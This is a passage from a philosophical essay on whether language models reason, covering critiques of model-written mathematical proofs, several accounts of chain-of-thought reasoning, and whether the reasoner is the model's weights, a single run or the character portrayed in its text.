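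An obvious objection is that people also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. Language models share neither with us, and we already know that they sometimes respond in strange and arbitrary ways. Tanswell and Berg therefore maintain that the argument is a specific worry about these machines rather than general scepticism.

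This answer weakens their conclusion. If the worry rests on the mere possibility of a deviant pattern, it applies to people as well. If it rests on the models' record of strange mistakes, it should fade as that record improves, but Tanswell and Berg say it would remain however much the record improved. They could still appeal to the difference in biology, but mathematicians also differ in biology from Lean, and they trust it because they understand how it works. A better version of the argument would be that nobody understands a language model that well.

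Formal checking removes most of the danger. Lean would reject "2 + 2 = 5" on line 1,389 as it would on any other line. Tanswell and Berg point out that if a language model translated the argument into Lean, it may have produced a valid proof of something else. This is a real risk when the model also translates the theorem. If a mathematician writes the formal statement herself, she only has to check that it and its definitions mean what she intends. Any proof of that statement that Lean accepts will then prove her theorem, however much it differs from the original argument.

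Their practical objection is stronger when proofs are not formally checked. Referees know the kinds of mistakes people make, and often look mainly at the overall idea of a proof. But a model can get a routine passage wrong where no competent mathematician would, and it is harder to stay alert for such mistakes as they become rarer.

Tanswell and Berg assume, rather than argue, that language models don't follow rules. A model that would behave oddly on line 1,389 of a proof would write the same 300-line proofs as a model that wouldn't. We can know that a theorem is true without knowing which rule its prover was following.

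### Reasoning, resemblance or reminder

Kempt and Lavie argue that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning. Reasoning models imitate people thinking out loud, use what they have written to correct themselves, and thereby solve problems that once required a human mind. The models' reasoning is brittle because they lack common sense and experience of the world. The argument assumes that simulated reasoning produces real results, as a simulated calculation does and a simulated storm does not. That seems plausible, but writing out steps that have no effect on the final answer would also simulate reasoning, even if the answer were correct, so Kempt and Lavie need to add that the answer depends on the steps.

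Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that only a language model's output resembles reasoning. A person who finds the lawn wet may infer that it rained, because that would explain it. A model gives the same explanation because such explanations follow such observations in its training text, and it doesn't check them against reality. Likewise, a chain of thought imitates how people set out their steps, a format associated with correct solutions. But if that were all, we would have no particular reason to expect a network to answer 31 when 18 is changed to 50, yet Wang and colleagues' stepwise networks did use the altered number. Floridi and colleagues also stress that models have no explicit logical rules, but Carroll's story is a warning against explaining anyone's inferences by explicit rules.

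Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, bases a similar verdict on mathematics. A language model is a Markov process, which means that the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present one, here the text in its context. Højer describes it as respecting a rule such as modus ponens if, whenever *y* follows from *x* by the rule,

P(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

for some small δ. Even then, he thinks, the model would only be reproducing regularities in its training text, and he would call this inference in the statistician's sense but not reasoning.

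The formula works as a definition of conforming to modus ponens only when there is a single conclusion to draw. If we add "If it rained, the match is off" to the student's premises, two conclusions follow. They can't both have a probability of 0.97, so even the best reasoner would fail to meet the definition. This illustrates Harman's point that implication doesn't settle what to infer. Being a Markov process doesn't rule out reasoning, since the student may be one herself if the description of her present state includes enough of her brain.

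Kambhampati compares the chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words hardly matter as long as they help the model retrieve something useful from the text it has learned from. This fits the dots, and perhaps Kimi-K2.5's dispensable sentences, but not the stepwise sums, where the answer depends on exactly which number is written down. A shopping list is also a memory aid, but it works only if it lists the right things. When a model's answer depends on its written results in this way, calling the text a memory aid doesn't count against calling the process reasoning, any more than it does for long multiplication on paper.

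### Whose reasoning it would be

If a model does reason in writing, it isn't obvious what the reasoner is. The weights are the most permanent candidate, and they contain whatever rules training has built into the network. But the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, and one conversation may reach the conclusion that the streets are wet while another reaches the conclusion that they are dry. If the weights were the reasoner, they would be accepting both conclusions at the same time. They seem closer to a reasoner's abilities than to the reasoner.

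A single run of the model is a better candidate for the reasoner. It has definite premises, takes steps in a definite order, and can withdraw a line it wrote earlier. Chalmers's virtual entity, bound to the memory of one conversation, is close to this. But one run can branch into many. Du and colleagues continued one chain 50 times, and some of the resulting runs reached different answers. Someone could also give a half-finished chain to another model to complete. Two sets of weights would then have produced one line of reasoning, and if the second model withdrew an early step, it is unclear whether it would be correcting its own mistake or someone else's.

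The third candidate is the character that the text portrays, the "I" who writes "maybe I made an error". Characters can reason without anyone reasoning as they do. Sherlock Holmes reasons from the clues to the culprit, but his author may have chosen the culprit first and invented the clues to fit. A model that reaches its answer without using its written steps resembles such an author. When Cox and colleagues' model called Messi a basketball player, the character had a reason for its answer, but the push to the activations had produced both. In a stepwise chain, however, the lines that the character gives as its reasons lead the run to its answer, and an error in one of them carries through to the conclusion.
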